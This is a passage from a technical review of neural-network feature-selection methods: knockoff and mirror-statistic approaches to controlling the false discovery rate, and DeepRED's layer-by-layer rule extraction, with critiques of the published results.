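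The two real applications are less convincing. In data on 97 men with prostate cancer, Deep-gKnock selected two of eight groups at a target false discovery rate of 20%. But Zhu and Zhao describe using the knockoff+ cutoff, which can't select fewer than five groups at that target, so they must have used a different rule.

The other application concerned 106 yeast proteins that control gene activity, 21 of which were known to regulate the cell cycle. Zhu and Zhao sorted the proteins into 20 clusters, and Deep-gKnock selected five clusters containing 26 proteins, including 11 of the known regulators. A random draw of 26 proteins would include about five known regulators. Zhu and Zhao calculated a probability of 0.002 of drawing at least 11, but they assumed that proteins are drawn individually, whereas the method selects whole clusters. One cluster consists of four known regulators, so randomly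 choosing clusters would produce high counts more often than randomly choosing individual proteins.

Selecting a group doesn't show which of its features matter. Selecting a group of ten features is correct even if nine of them are null. This loss of detail is often acceptable in genetics, where neighbouring variants can be almost interchangeable. Conventional studies test one variant at a time and, according to *GhostKnockoff inference empowers identification of putative causal variants in genome-wide association studies*, often select variants that are merely correlated with the causal ones. Chu, Gu and colleagues (2024) apply group knockoffs to genetic data in *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to genome-wide association studies*.

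### Hidden factors and time series

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2021) return to single features and the usual null hypothesis in *DeepLINK*. They construct the knockoffs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. A paired network then scores the knockoffs. The paper on *DeepPIG*, a later method with paired layers, describes DeepLINK's autoencoder as a flexible nonlinear factor model.

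A factor model assumes that a few hidden quantities explain why the features are related. For example, diet might affect the abundance of many gut bacteria at once. Each feature is then

X_j = c_j(F) + E_j,

where F stands for the hidden factors and the noise terms E_j are independent of F and of each other. If we knew F, we could make a valid knockoff by keeping c_j(F) and drawing new noise from the same distribution. Swapping the feature with its knockoff would only exchange two equivalent noise terms.

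In practice the autoencoder has to estimate the shared part. If it compresses the data too little, it also reproduces some of the noise, so the knockoffs become near-copies of the original features and power falls. If it compresses too much, some shared variation remains in the noise terms. Fresh independent noise lacks this variation, so the knockoffs are too weakly correlated with the other features, much like shuffled columns.

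DeepLINK-T extends the approach to time series. It selects whole series, such as one bacterium's abundance over several months, so a swap exchanges an entire series with its knockoff. The knockoffs must preserve how each series depends on its own past and on the other series. Drawing each time point separately would lose the dependence on the past, even if the correlations between series were right at every time point.

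### When two separate effects look like an interaction

*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) selects pairs of features that interact. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces its successor, Diamond. Both methods search for non-additive interactions. Features X1 and X2 have such an interaction if the function can't be written as the sum of a part without x1 and a part without x2. For example, x1·x2 is a non-additive interaction, but log(x1·x2) is not, because it equals log x1 + log x2.

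The null hypothesis is harder to define. Both papers assume a set of pairs such that, once these are known, Y is independent of all other pairs, but more than one set can satisfy this condition. If Y is x1·x2 + x3·x4, the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) satisfy it because they contain all four features. So do (1, 3) and (2, 4), although neither pair interacts. In the simulations, both papers instead count a pair as a true interaction if it interacts in the formula that generated Y. This is the sensible reading, and it makes every other pair null.

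Both methods train a model on the features and their knockoffs and then score every pair, except a feature with its own knockoff. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs of two original features, 870 mixed pairs of a feature and a knockoff, and 435 pairs of two knockoffs. Diamond estimates the false discovery proportion at a given cutoff as

(mixed pairs − knockoff pairs) / original pairs,

where each count includes only the pairs that reach the cutoff. It takes the lowest cutoff at which this estimate is at most q.

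The subtraction makes sense because each false selection adds, on average, one more mixed pair than knockoff pairs. If both features are irrelevant, the two mixed pairs and the knockoff pair are each as likely to reach the cutoff as the original pair, so each false selection adds an average of two mixed pairs and one knockoff pair. If only X1 is relevant, the original pair (X1, X2) resembles only the mixed pair (X1, X̃2), so the difference is again one.

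The count fails when both features are relevant but don't interact, because replacing either with a knockoff leaves only one strong feature in the pair. Suppose Y is the sum of ten features, which form 45 pairs with no interactions. If the score favours pairs of strong features, all 45 could outrank every pair that contains a knockoff. The estimated proportion of false selections would then be zero even though every selection was false, and better knockoffs wouldn't correct the estimate.

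Many interaction scores favour such pairs. For each hidden unit, one of DeepROCK's scores multiplies together the two features' weights into the unit and the unit's weight on the output, then adds up these products over all units. Suppose a unit receives x1 + x2, with both features between 0 and 1. DeepROCK's hidden units pass positive inputs on unchanged, so this one outputs x1 + x2, which is purely additive. But if its weight on the output is also 1, the pair scores 1·1·1 = 1, while two knockoffs that enter with weights of 0.01 score only 0.0001.

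The other main score averages the function's second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one feature changes with the other. This score is zero for an exactly additive function, but a trained network only approximates such a function, and its errors may be larger for strong features. Chen, Noble and Lu found that neither score controlled the FDR on its own.

### Removing the additive part

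DeepROCK divides each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two single-feature scores:

calibrated score = |score of the pair| / √|score of X_i · score of X_j|.

In the example, the single-feature scores are 1 for the strong features and 0.01 for the knockoffs, so the calibrated pair scores are 1/1 = 1 and 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. The division only reduces the gap from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. Path products can also cancel in a single-feature score, leaving it close to zero. The division then inflates the score of every pair that includes that feature.

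Diamond uses a regression instead of a fixed formula:

1. Compute a score for every feature, every knockoff and every pair.
2. Predict each pair's score from a sum of contributions from its two members, including a bias term for features that tend to score highly regardless of Y.
3. Subtract the prediction and use the remainder as the pair's interaction score.

For example, suppose the regression predicts a score of 3 for each pair of three relevant features. If the actual scores are 3.1, 2.9 and 7, the remainders are 0.1, −0.1 and 4, and only the last pair stands out. The approach relies on most pairs not interacting. If one feature interacts with many others, the regression can count part of these interactions as the feature's individual contribution and subtract it.

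As printed, DeepROCK's formula also divides by all pairs above the cutoff, including those with knockoffs, while Diamond's divides by only the original pairs. If ten original pairs, four mixed pairs and one knockoff pair are above the cutoff, Diamond's estimate is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3, but DeepROCK's is 3/15 = 0.2. A target of 20% would therefore allow this selection under DeepROCK's rule but not under Diamond's. Diamond's rule is more sensible because the selection contains only original pairs.

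The usual coin-flip argument doesn't prove that either rule controls the FDR. Swapping X1 with its knockoff changes every pair that contains X1, so the pairs' signs aren't independent. The evidence for error control therefore comes mainly from simulations.

Both papers used ten test functions with 30 features, of which ten affected the response. Each of 20 repetitions used 20,000 observations, half of them for training, and the target false discovery rate (FDR) was 20%. Without calibration, DeepROCK's scores gave almost perfect power but an FDR above the target. Calibration lowered the FDR to far below the target. Adding the paired layer greatly increased power.

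Diamond also stayed within the target with several kinds of networks and tree-based models. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that it did so even with knockoffs they considered invalid, which they made by shuffling each column separately. But they drew the feature values from a uniform distribution, apparently independently. If so, there were no correlations for the shuffling to destroy, and the shuffled columns were valid knockoffs. The test therefore gives little reason to trust poor knockoffs on correlated data.

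### Interactions among fruit-fly genes

The most detailed genetic application of these methods uses data from fruit-fly embryos. The response is whether each of 7,809 stretches of DNA can switch on a gene in a spatial pattern. The 36 features measure how strongly 23 gene-regulating proteins bind to the DNA and how common 13 chemical marks are on the proteins that package it.

With a target of 10%, DeepROCK selected 17 pairs of proteins with one score and 14 with the other. Of the 17, 9 were on a list of well-known interactions and a database of experimentally verified interactions supported 3 more, leaving 5 (29%) without support. Of the 14, the list included 7 and the database supported 4 more, leaving 3 (21%). These shares exceed the target, but both reference lists are incomplete, so some unsupported pairs may be real. The listed proteins also interact biologically, but they need not have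 non-additive effects on the response.

Chen, Noble and Lu attribute the unsupported pairs to transitive effects. For example, the proteins Snail and Zelda may score highly as a pair because each interacts with a third protein, Twist. This could explain the score, but it doesn't make the selection correct. In the function x1·x2 + x2·x3, the first term leaves out x3 and the second leaves out x1, so X1 and X3 don't interact by the papers' own definition. Chen, Jiang and colleagues nevertheless say that transitive interactions fit the definition.

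On the same data, three of Diamond's top five pairs were on the list of known interactions when it used an ordinary network, and all five were when it used a transformer. None of the top five pairs from a method based on permutation p-values were on the list. Diamond also ranked Snail and Twist highly as a pair, and high levels of Twist reduced Snail's contribution to the prediction. This fits earlier research that found the two proteins compete for very similar binding sites.

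The medical applications have weaker support. Using three types of model, Diamond found an interaction between body-mass index and blood triglycerides in data from 442 diabetes patients. Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which both are associated with diabetes, but the same associations would appear if their effects were additive, with no interaction.

The papers also use different standards of evidence. For American mortality data, Chen, Noble and Lu say that the literature supports 6 of 7 pairs with one score and 10 of 12 with the other. These include blood urea nitrogen and potassium, which they justify by combining two facts about kidney disease. The Diamond paper uses the same argument but lists this pair among those without direct support. It finds direct support for only three of its top ten pairs.

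### The largest penalty that a weight survives

Liao and colleagues return to single features and an ordinary network without a paired layer. They train it repeatedly with L1 penalties of different strengths and record the largest penalty at which each weight is still nonzero:

Z = sup{λ : θ(λ) ≠ 0},

where θ(λ) is the weight after training with penalty λ. This adapts Barber and Candès's original idea of recording when a feature enters the Lasso. A feature's importance is the sum of these penalties over its first-layer weights. The statistic W_j combines the scores of a feature and its knockoff as Barber and Candès did, except that ties count in the feature's favour, which breaks the symmetry between the two. This could matter if the analyst tries only a few penalties. A second version also multiplies each score by the path products through the network.

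To reduce the effect of randomness in training, they repeat the procedure ten times on the same data and knockoffs and keep the features selected in at least half of the runs. In a simulation with 100 normally distributed features, 33 of them relevant, this voting raised the power from 0.43 to 0.79 with no false discoveries at a target rate of 10%.

Some of the reported gains are inconsistent with the voting rule. In a three-class simulation with 20 relevant features, the average power was 0.25 for single runs and 1.00 after voting. A power of 1.00 after voting requires every relevant feature to appear in at least half of the runs, so the average power of those runs must be at least 0.5. The reported standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.00, so chance can't explain the gap, and the two figures must come from different kinds of run.

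Liao and colleagues also compared their method with others on a data set with 100 features, again with 33 relevant. DeepPINK selected three features, two of them irrelevant. The paper reports an FDR of 0.67, but this is the FDP of a single selection, so it can't show whether DeepPINK controls the FDR. DeepLINK and the original linear filter each selected four features, all relevant.

This comparison used a target of 10%, and at that level knockoff+ selects either no features or at least ten. The lists of three and four features must come from a different cutoff, probably the plain filter that Liao and colleagues use for their own method. Lu and colleagues used knockoff+ for DeepPINK, so the comparison doesn't test DeepPINK as they designed it.

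The FDR of Liao and colleagues' own method exceeds the target when the features have a skewed distribution. With 50 gamma-distributed features and a target of 10%, the FDR reached 29%, and it was still as high as 25% with voting. They acknowledge the problem and suggest that their knockoffs, which match only means and covariances, may be inadequate for such data. Some of their supplementary results also need correcting, because they list 200 relevant features out of a total of 150.

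They then applied the methods to 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. Using the seven features that their best version selected, a model predicted whether a tumour was malignant with 98.25% accuracy, compared with 95.61% using the two that DeepPINK selected. They chose that version because it had the highest accuracy of the three they tried. Another reached only 79.82%. Accuracy also doesn't measure false discoveries. The seven features include both the largest radius and the largest perimeter of the cell nuclei, which are nearly copies of each other, and a model can predict well with both even if one is null.

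### Scores from a pretrained network

All these methods train at least one new model for each data set. *Knockoff-ML*, a method for health records, can use many types of model, but it still trains the chosen model on the features and knockoffs. It then computes importance scores from SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the inputs.

*SelectPFN* avoids this by training a single network in advance on many simulated data sets. The simulation determines which features are relevant, so the network can learn to recognise them. Given a new data set, the network takes the whole table as input and, in one pass without further training, outputs for each feature a probability that the response depends on it.

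To control the FDR, the analyst adds knockoff columns to the table and mixes them randomly with the originals. The statistic is

W_j = q_j − q̃_j,

where q_j and q̃_j are the network's probabilities for the feature and its knockoff. The network's design makes its answer for a column independent of the column's position, so W_j has the flip-sign property even if the pretraining went badly or the simulated data look nothing like the real data. The knockoffs themselves still have to be valid.

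The network also performed well on nonlinear relations that were not part of its training. In tests with up to 500 features, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.23 to 0.28 higher than those of the Lasso, two Bayesian tree methods and two sparse neural networks. This area is 1 if every relevant feature ranks above every irrelevant one. About 7% of the network's selections were false, and it took 0.04 seconds per data set. At that speed, the 50 runs for an e-value procedure would take a few seconds, not counting the time to generate the knockoffs, and would not require training 50 new networks.

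With real responses, SelectPFN selected about two features per data set, and 11% of its selections were known to be null, compared with 28% to 60% for competing methods. But at a target of 20%, knockoff+ can't select just two features, so an analyst who wants the exact guarantee may have to accept an empty list. The probabilities alone don't provide that guarantee because, as the paper proves, good average performance on simulated data doesn't ensure error control for a particular data set.

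Pretraining also affects which features the network can detect. At first, it detected 6% of the features that matter solely through an interaction, like the two coin flips whose disagreement determines Y. Adding more such cases to the simulated data raised this to 36%, and a larger network reached 52%.

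## Error control for networks without knockoff variables

The knockoff filter can estimate the number of false discoveries from the negative scores because a null feature's score is as likely to be negative as positive. Any other score with this symmetry allows the same estimate, and several methods produce such scores without modelling the distribution of the features.

### Adding and subtracting noise

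*Controlling False Discovery Rate Using Gaussian Mirrors* (2019) presents one such score for linear models. Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, adapt it to networks. They replace feature X_j with two noisy versions,

X_j + c_j·Z_j and X_j − c_j·Z_j,

where Z_j is a column of independent standard normal noise and c_j sets its size. If L⁺ and L⁻ are the importance scores of the two versions, the mirror score is

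M_j = |L⁺ + L⁻| − |L⁺ − L⁻|.

In a linear regression, L⁺ and L⁻ are the two coefficients. Their sum is the total coefficient on X_j, and their difference is the coefficient on the added noise, so the score compares the feature's effect with that of the noise. A relevant feature might get coefficients of 0.9 and 0.7, for a score of 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. A null feature might get 0.1 and −0.2, for a score of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

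Null scores are symmetric around zero only if c_j makes the two versions uncorrelated given the other features. Xing and colleagues prove this symmetry only for linear models. For networks, they choose c_j with a more general measure of dependence, sum the products of weights along paths as DeepPINK does, and rely on simulations for evidence of error control.

One simulation used real genetic variants from 292 tomato varieties, with 30 relevant variants and a target FDR of 0.2. The most powerful version of the mirror method, which trains a separate network for each feature that passes an initial screening, found 86% to 96% of the relevant variants, while DeepPINK found 40% to 61%. But the mirror method's FDR rose from 0.171 with 100 variants to 0.296 with 2,000, which is more than the slight inflation Xing and colleagues describe.

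### Agreement between two halves of the data

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting*, need no added noise. They randomly split the observations into two halves and estimate a signed coefficient for each feature on each half. If the two estimates for feature j are a_j and b_j, the mirror score is

M_j = sign(a_j·b_j)·f(|a_j|, |b_j|),

where f can be the smaller of the two magnitudes, their product or their sum. For a relevant feature, the two estimates usually have the same sign, so the score is positive. For a null feature, the signs agree only half the time if at least one of the estimates is symmetric around zero. Reversing the sign of that estimate reverses the sign of M_j and leaves its magnitude alone.

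The cutoff rule is essentially the same as in the plain knockoff filter, but the guarantee is weaker because symmetric scores need not have independent signs. Suppose the null scores were all positive in half of all studies and all negative in the rest. Each score would be symmetric, but in half the studies the filter would have no negative null scores to count and could select every null feature. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that the null scores depend only weakly on each other, and their guarantee holds in the limit of many features.

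Splitting also reduces power, since each estimate uses only half the observations. *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic* (2025) argues that this loss of power limits the method in high-dimensional studies with small samples. *PRADAS* (2026) chooses the sizes of the two parts from the data. Dai and colleagues instead repeat the split many times. In a run that selects k features, each selected feature scores 1/k and the others score 0. A feature's inclusion rate is its average score over all runs. They discard features in order of increasing inclusion rate, as long as the discarded rates add up to at most q, and select the rest. The rule's guarantee requires relevant features to tend to have higher rates than null ones.

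### Summing the gradients of two networks

A deep network has no signed coefficient for each feature, so Sawaya uses the slope of the output with respect to the feature:

1. Split the observations randomly into two equal halves.
2. Train one network on each half. Both have the same architecture and settings but independent random starting weights, and the number of updates is fixed in advance.
3. For each feature, add up the slopes ∂f/∂x_j over all the observations in a network's own half. This gives two sums, ξ_j1 and ξ_j2.
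4. Combine them into M_j = sign(ξ_j1·ξ_j2)·ψ(|ξ_j1|, |ξ_j2|), where ψ is, for example, the smaller magnitude.
5. Choose the cutoff by counting negative scores, as before.

If ψ returns the smaller magnitude, sums of 40 and 30 give a score of 30, and sums of 5 and −8 give a score of −5. The networks need no paired layer or extra columns, but as with DeepPINK, an analyst can't use the method to explain a network she has already trained.

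### Why the null sums are symmetric

Sawaya's argument relies on rotating the data. Suppose there are three features and Y depends only on X_1. Rotating every observation around the X_1 axis mixes X_2 and X_3 but leaves X_1, and therefore Y, unchanged. If the features are independent standard normal variables, the rotated data set is exactly as likely as the original.

We can train a network on each version, rotating the first layer's starting weights along with the data. Every first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of all the features, and rotating both the features and the weights leaves this sum unchanged. The two networks therefore make the same predictions and errors, and their first-layer updates differ only by the rotation. This remains true after any number of updates, so the gradient sums also differ only by the rotation.

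Since the rotated data and starting weights are as likely as the originals, the pair of gradient sums for X_2 and X_3 is equally likely to point in any direction, so each sum is distributed symmetrically around zero. With many null features, each sum is also approximately normal after rescaling, and any two are nearly independent. These results hold even if the network fits poorly or training doesn't converge.

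Suppose only that reversing the signs of any set of null columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. By the same reasoning, reversing the sign of a null column in one half reverses its gradient sum there, and thus the sign of M_j, without affecting any other score. The signs of the null scores are then independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, as they are with knockoffs, so the knockoff+ cutoff would control the FDR exactly for any number of features. This version covers independent features that take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, which Sawaya's theorem excludes. It also covers the Adam optimiser, which breaks the rotation argument because it rescales each weight separately.

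### What the theorem assumes

Sawaya proves that the FDR is at most q in the limit as the number of features grows. The result places no limits on the sample size, the depth and width of the network or the number of updates. Its main assumptions are:

- **Multi-index model:** Y depends on the features only through some weighted sums, plus noise. The number of these sums must grow more slowly than the number of features.
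- **Rotation-invariant design:** any rotation that preserves those weighted sums leaves the distribution of the feature table unchanged.
- **Dense first layer:** every first-layer unit receives all the features. Later layers can have almost any structure, including convolutions and attention.
- **Data-independent training schedule:** the learning rates and batches for stochastic gradient descent don't depend on the data, and the starting weights of the first layer are themselves rotation-invariant. Sawaya notes that stopping at an update chosen from the same data would need a separate argument.
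- **Enough relevant features:** they make up a share of all features that doesn't shrink to zero, and their scores already stand out.

The last assumption is demanding. At a target of 0.1, when features are ranked by the magnitude of their scores, some fixed fraction at the top must contain more than 82% relevant features if all relevant features have positive scores, or more than 91% if 5% of them have negative scores. The theorem therefore gives no assurance when the network ranks the features poorly, and an analyst can't check this condition without knowing which features are relevant.

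### Correlated and discrete features

Real data usually violate rotation invariance. When variances are finite, the condition requires all null features to have the same variance and be uncorrelated with each other and with the relevant weighted sums. Standardising the columns can equalise the variances but doesn't remove the correlations. Discrete features violate the condition because rotating a table of zeros and ones produces other values. A mutation present in 5% of samples also fails the weaker sign-reversal condition, since its values after centring are 0.95 and −0.05.

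Correlation with a relevant feature can directly cause false discoveries. Suppose Y equals X_1, and X_2 is null but has a correlation of 0.5 with X_1. In a linear model that starts with zero weights, the first gradient step moves the weight on X_2 half as far as the weight on X_1, in the same direction. This happens in both halves of the data, so X_2 gets a positive mirror score. Training to convergence would remove most of this weight, but a network whose training stops early keeps some of it.

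Sawaya tested correlated features in a simulation and reports that the FDR stayed under control. Neighbouring columns had a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halved with each further column of distance. The relevant features were the first half of the columns, so only the few null features just past the midpoint were noticeably correlated with a relevant one. Scattering the relevant features among the null ones would be a much harder test.

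### Comparison with DeepLINK and the Neural Gaussian Mirror

Sawaya compared the methods on 500 features, half of them relevant, with a target FDR of 0.1 and 20 runs per setting. The new method used three architectures: a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a network of dense layers), a convolutional network and an LSTM (a recurrent network). The table shows the FDR and then the power for independent normal features.

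| Method | 2,000 samples | 1,000 samples | 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawaya, MLP | 0.075 / 0.830 | 0.060 / 0.186 | 0.087 / 0.031 |
| Sawaya, convolutional | 0.094 / 0.998 | 0.075 / 0.546 | 0.087 / 0.057 |
| Sawaya, LSTM | 0.101 / 1.000 | 0.072 / 0.637 | 0.047 / 0.040 |
| DeepLINK | 0.089 / 0.999 | 0.065 / 0.467 | 0.019 / 0.003 |
| Neural Gaussian Mirror | 0.086 / 0.851 | 0.131 / 0.658 | 0.242 / 0.380 |

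With 1,000 samples, Sawaya's method found more relevant features than DeepLINK with an LSTM but far fewer with an MLP. The architecture thus mattered more than the choice between these two methods, and Sawaya leaves open which architectures have high power. With 500 samples, each of Sawaya's networks trained on only 250 observations, and the methods that met the target found almost no relevant features.

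The Neural Gaussian Mirror kept more power in the smaller samples but exceeded the target FDR. With 1,000 samples, its FDR averaged 0.131 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.031, so the standard error of the average is about 0.007 and the excess is unlikely to be chance. However, Sawaya had to simplify the method to make it practical to run, by first screening out at least half of the features and trying only six noise sizes, which may have contributed to the excess.

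Sawaya also tested independent features with heavy tails, which violate rotation invariance. With 2,000 samples, the new method's FDR stayed between 0.043 and 0.072, although the MLP's power fell to 0.363. The sign-reversal argument suggests that error control held because these features are still symmetric around zero.

### Effects that average out

Summing slopes can hide a strong effect. Sawaya points out that if Y is an even function of a weighted sum s, so that s and −s give the same response, the slopes at s and −s cancel. For normal features, the average slope is then zero. DeepPINK's path products cancel in the same way for the function |x|.

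The simulations did not have this problem because the main part of the response was (s − 2)², where s is a weighted sum of the 250 relevant features. Its slope with respect to s is 2(s − 2), which averages −4. If the response had contained s² instead, the average slope of this part would have been zero, and more data would not have helped.

The problem is also harder to fix than in DeepPINK. Averaging the absolute slopes would prevent cancellation, but the averages would never be negative, so the two halves would always agree in sign. Knockoff methods can use an unsigned importance score because they get the sign by comparing the feature with its knockoff copy.

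### A known distribution or a symmetric one

Model-X knockoffs require a known feature distribution, while Sawaya's method requires a symmetric one that need not be known. Independent normal features with known variances meet both conditions, and knockoffs then have the advantage because their guarantee is exact. Sawaya's method is therefore most useful when the features are symmetric but their distribution is otherwise unknown.

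Neither condition is easy to meet for correlated genes. An analyst can improve her knockoffs by collecting more observations without responses to estimate the distribution better, but more data doesn't make a correlated design symmetric.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (Wen, Ren and Zou, 2026) requires neither condition and assumes instead that the trained model approaches the best possible predictor. Wen, Ren and Zou train the model on part of the data and score each feature X_j by how much the error on the rest increases when X_j is set to a constant in every row. They measure the error with the real values and the error with the constant on different random halves of the held-out data, so the score of a feature that the model ignores is approximately symmetric around zero. They draw a new random split for each feature so that the null scores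 do not share the same noise. The method also works for even functions such as |x|, because setting x to a constant increases the error in predicting |x|.

This score measures how much the model relies on a feature, which matches the feature's importance in the data only if the model is close to ideal. If a network relies on a null feature that nearly copies a relevant one, replacing the copy with a constant increases the error, and the copy can be mistaken for a discovery. Wen and colleagues show that in a linear model, their measure of a relevant feature's importance doesn't shrink as the feature's correlation with another rises. But their calculation uses the ideal model, and a near-copy still makes the relevant feature's coefficient hard to estimate from limited data.

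## DeepRED: extracting rules layer by layer

Unlike most of the selection methods, rule extraction can explain a network that is already in use. DeepRED does this for networks with several hidden layers by describing each layer in terms of the layer below and then merging the descriptions.

### Pedagogical and decompositional extraction

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies extraction methods by how much of the network they use. A pedagogical method uses only the inputs and outputs, and can run the network on any case to get a prediction. A decompositional method describes each hidden and output unit separately, then combines these descriptions into rules for the whole network. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

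TREPAN is a pedagogical method that produces a decision tree, a series of tests on the inputs in which each path from the first test to a final class is one rule. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data near the bottom of the tree because every test divides the training cases into smaller groups. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoid this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests on a path and labelling them with the network's predictions. In their experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test.

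TREPAN extends the tree wherever this could most improve fidelity. The priority of a node is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If 30% of inputs reach a node and the tree and the network disagree on 10% of them, its priority is 0.03. TREPAN would first extend a node that 10% of inputs reach with 40% disagreement, because its priority is 0.04. Tests can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". A test for at least 3 of 6 conditions replaces 20 ordinary three-term rules.

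Craven and Shavlik extracted trees with at most 15 tests from networks with no more than one hidden layer. Average fidelity on each of the four data sets was between 85.7% and 95.9%. The extracted trees were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. For heart disease, for example, accuracy was 84.5% for the networks, 81.8% for TREPAN's trees and 71.0% for trees trained directly.

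They describe all the trees as close approximations of the networks, which somewhat overstates the result for the data set with the lowest fidelity. The task there was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. TREPAN's trees classified 87.6% of cases correctly but agreed with the networks in only 85.7%.

Another weakness is that TREPAN generates inputs by drawing each feature from its own distribution, which ignores correlations between features, as shuffling the columns would. Many of these inputs are therefore combinations that never occur in practice, and the tree may use some of its tests to model how the network treats them. But the inputs can also give different values to two columns that are identical in the data, and so can show which one the network uses.

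### CRED and networks with one hidden layer

DeepRED builds directly on CRED, a decompositional method that Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. CRED uses C4.5, a standard algorithm for building decision trees. C4.5 evaluates every test on a single variable, such as "x1 is greater than 0.4", and picks the one that best separates the classes. It then repeats this within each resulting group until nearly all the examples in the group belong to one class or the group is too small to split.

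CRED first fits a tree that predicts the network's output from the activations of the hidden units. It then fits further trees that predict, from the inputs, whether each term in the first tree holds. Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, the master's thesis behind DeepRED, gives a small example. The first tree yields one rule for class 1:

if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, then class 1,

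where h1 and h2 are the activations of two hidden units. The second round of trees describes both terms by the inputs i0 and i1, where i1 is a category a, b or c:

- h2 > 0.5 if i0 > 0.5, or if i0 ≤ 0.5 and i1 = a, or if i0 ≤ 0.5 and i1 = b.
- h1 ≤ 0.6 if i0 ≤ 0.4.

Substituting these descriptions into the original rule gives three candidates. One requires i0 to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.4, which is impossible, so CRED deletes it. In the other two, i0 ≤ 0.4 makes i0 ≤ 0.5 redundant. The final rules are "if i0 ≤ 0.4 and i1 = a, then class 1" and "if i0 ≤ 0.4 and i1 = b, then class 1".

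### The steps of DeepRED

Zilke and colleagues extend this procedure to any number of hidden layers. For each class, DeepRED works as follows:

1. Run the training cases through the network and record its predictions and the activation of every hidden unit.
2. Fit a C4.5 tree that predicts from the last hidden layer whether the network chooses the class. Turn the tree into rules.
3. Treat each distinct term in these rules as a new yes-or-no target. For the term h1 > 0.6, label every training case by whether its activation of h1 exceeds 0.6. Then fit a tree that predicts this label from the layer below.
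4. Repeat step 3 layer by layer until the trees use the inputs themselves.
5. Starting from the output, replace every term with the rules that describe it in the layer below, until only inputs remain.
6. After each round of replacement, delete rules whose terms contradict each other and terms that another term makes redundant.

DeepRED fits trees only for terms used in the rules for the layer above, so it ignores any hidden unit that appears in no rule. It also never examines the weights and needs only the record of which activations occur together. In their conference slides, Zilke and colleagues describe the method as decompositional with respect to the neurons but pedagogical with respect to each neuron's behaviour.

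Each tree is an approximation, and the errors can add up. If the descriptions of three terms are each wrong for 2% of cases, a rule that combines them can be wrong for up to 6%, and the next layer adds more errors. Trees also approximate some units poorly. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 can compute whether x1 is at least x2, but a tree has to approximate this diagonal boundary in steps parallel to the axes. Zilke notes that in the worst case, C4.5 needs a separate split for every training example.

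### A parity network by hand

Zilke built a network by hand to compute the parity of eight binary inputs. Parity generalises XOR, so the output is on when an odd number of inputs are 1. The network consists of copies of a small block that detects whether two values differ. A version with four inputs uses three of these blocks and is small enough to work through by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each unit outputs 1 ("on") if its weighted sum is positive and 0 ("off") otherwise.

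The block for x1 and x2 has three units:

- a12 computes 7·x1 + 7·x2 − 10. The sum is 4 when both inputs are 1 and negative otherwise, so a12 is on only when both are 1.
- n12 computes 3 − 7·x1 − 7·x2, so it is on only when neither input is 1.
- d12 computes 3 − 7·a12 − 7·n12. It is on only when a12 and n12 are both off, meaning that x1 and x2 differ.

A second block computes d34 from x3 and x4 in the same way. The final block combines d12 and d34. Its unit a is on when both are on, its unit n is on when neither is on, and the output is on when a and n are both off. The network therefore has three hidden layers, with four, two and two units.

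If DeepRED has all 16 possible inputs as training cases, C4.5 can find these descriptions:

| Term | Rules from the layer below |
|---|---|
| output on | a off and n off |
| a off | d12 off, or (d12 on and d34 off) |
| n off | d12 on, or (d12 off and d34 on) |
| d12 on | a12 off and n12 off |
| d12 off | a12 on, or (a12 off and n12 on) |
| a12 on | x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 |
| a12 off | x1 = 0, or (x1 = 1 and x2 = 0) |
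| n12 on | x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 |
| n12 off | x1 = 1, or (x1 = 0 and x2 = 1) |

The descriptions of d34, a34 and n34 have the same form, with x3 and x4.

The merging starts with the rule "a off and n off". Each term has two descriptions, so there are four combinations. Two require d12 to be both on and off, so DeepRED deletes them. The remaining two turn the output on if d12 is off and d34 is on, or if d12 is on and d34 is off.

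In the next round, "d12 off" has two descriptions and "d34 on" has one, so the first of these rules becomes two:

- a12 on, a34 off and n34 off
- a12 off, n12 on, a34 off and n34 off

The other rule also becomes two, for a total of four. Finally, DeepRED replaces the first-layer units with inputs. The rule with three terms has 1·2·2 = 4 combinations, and the one with four terms has 2·1·2·2 = 8. With their counterparts from the other half of the network, that makes 24 candidate rules. Sixteen are impossible, and the other eight each describe one of the inputs with an odd number of ones, such as "x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 and x4 = 1". These eight rules have 32 terms altogether.

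### Why the number of rules explodes

The parity example stays small because most combinations contradict each other. In general, if a rule has three terms and each term has four rules describing it in the layer below, substitution can produce 4³ = 64 rules. If those describing rules also have three terms each, the 64 new rules have up to nine terms each. If each of the nine terms again has four rules, the next substitution can turn a single nine-term rule into 4⁹ = 262,144 rules, and all 64 into almost 17 million.

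Deleting impossible rules helps most when there are few inputs. If each block has two binary inputs, any two terms are likely to contradict each other on one of them. When the inputs are hundreds of pixels, the terms often involve different pixels and can't contradict each other, so fewer combinations can be deleted. Later algorithms avoid much of this growth in the number of rules.

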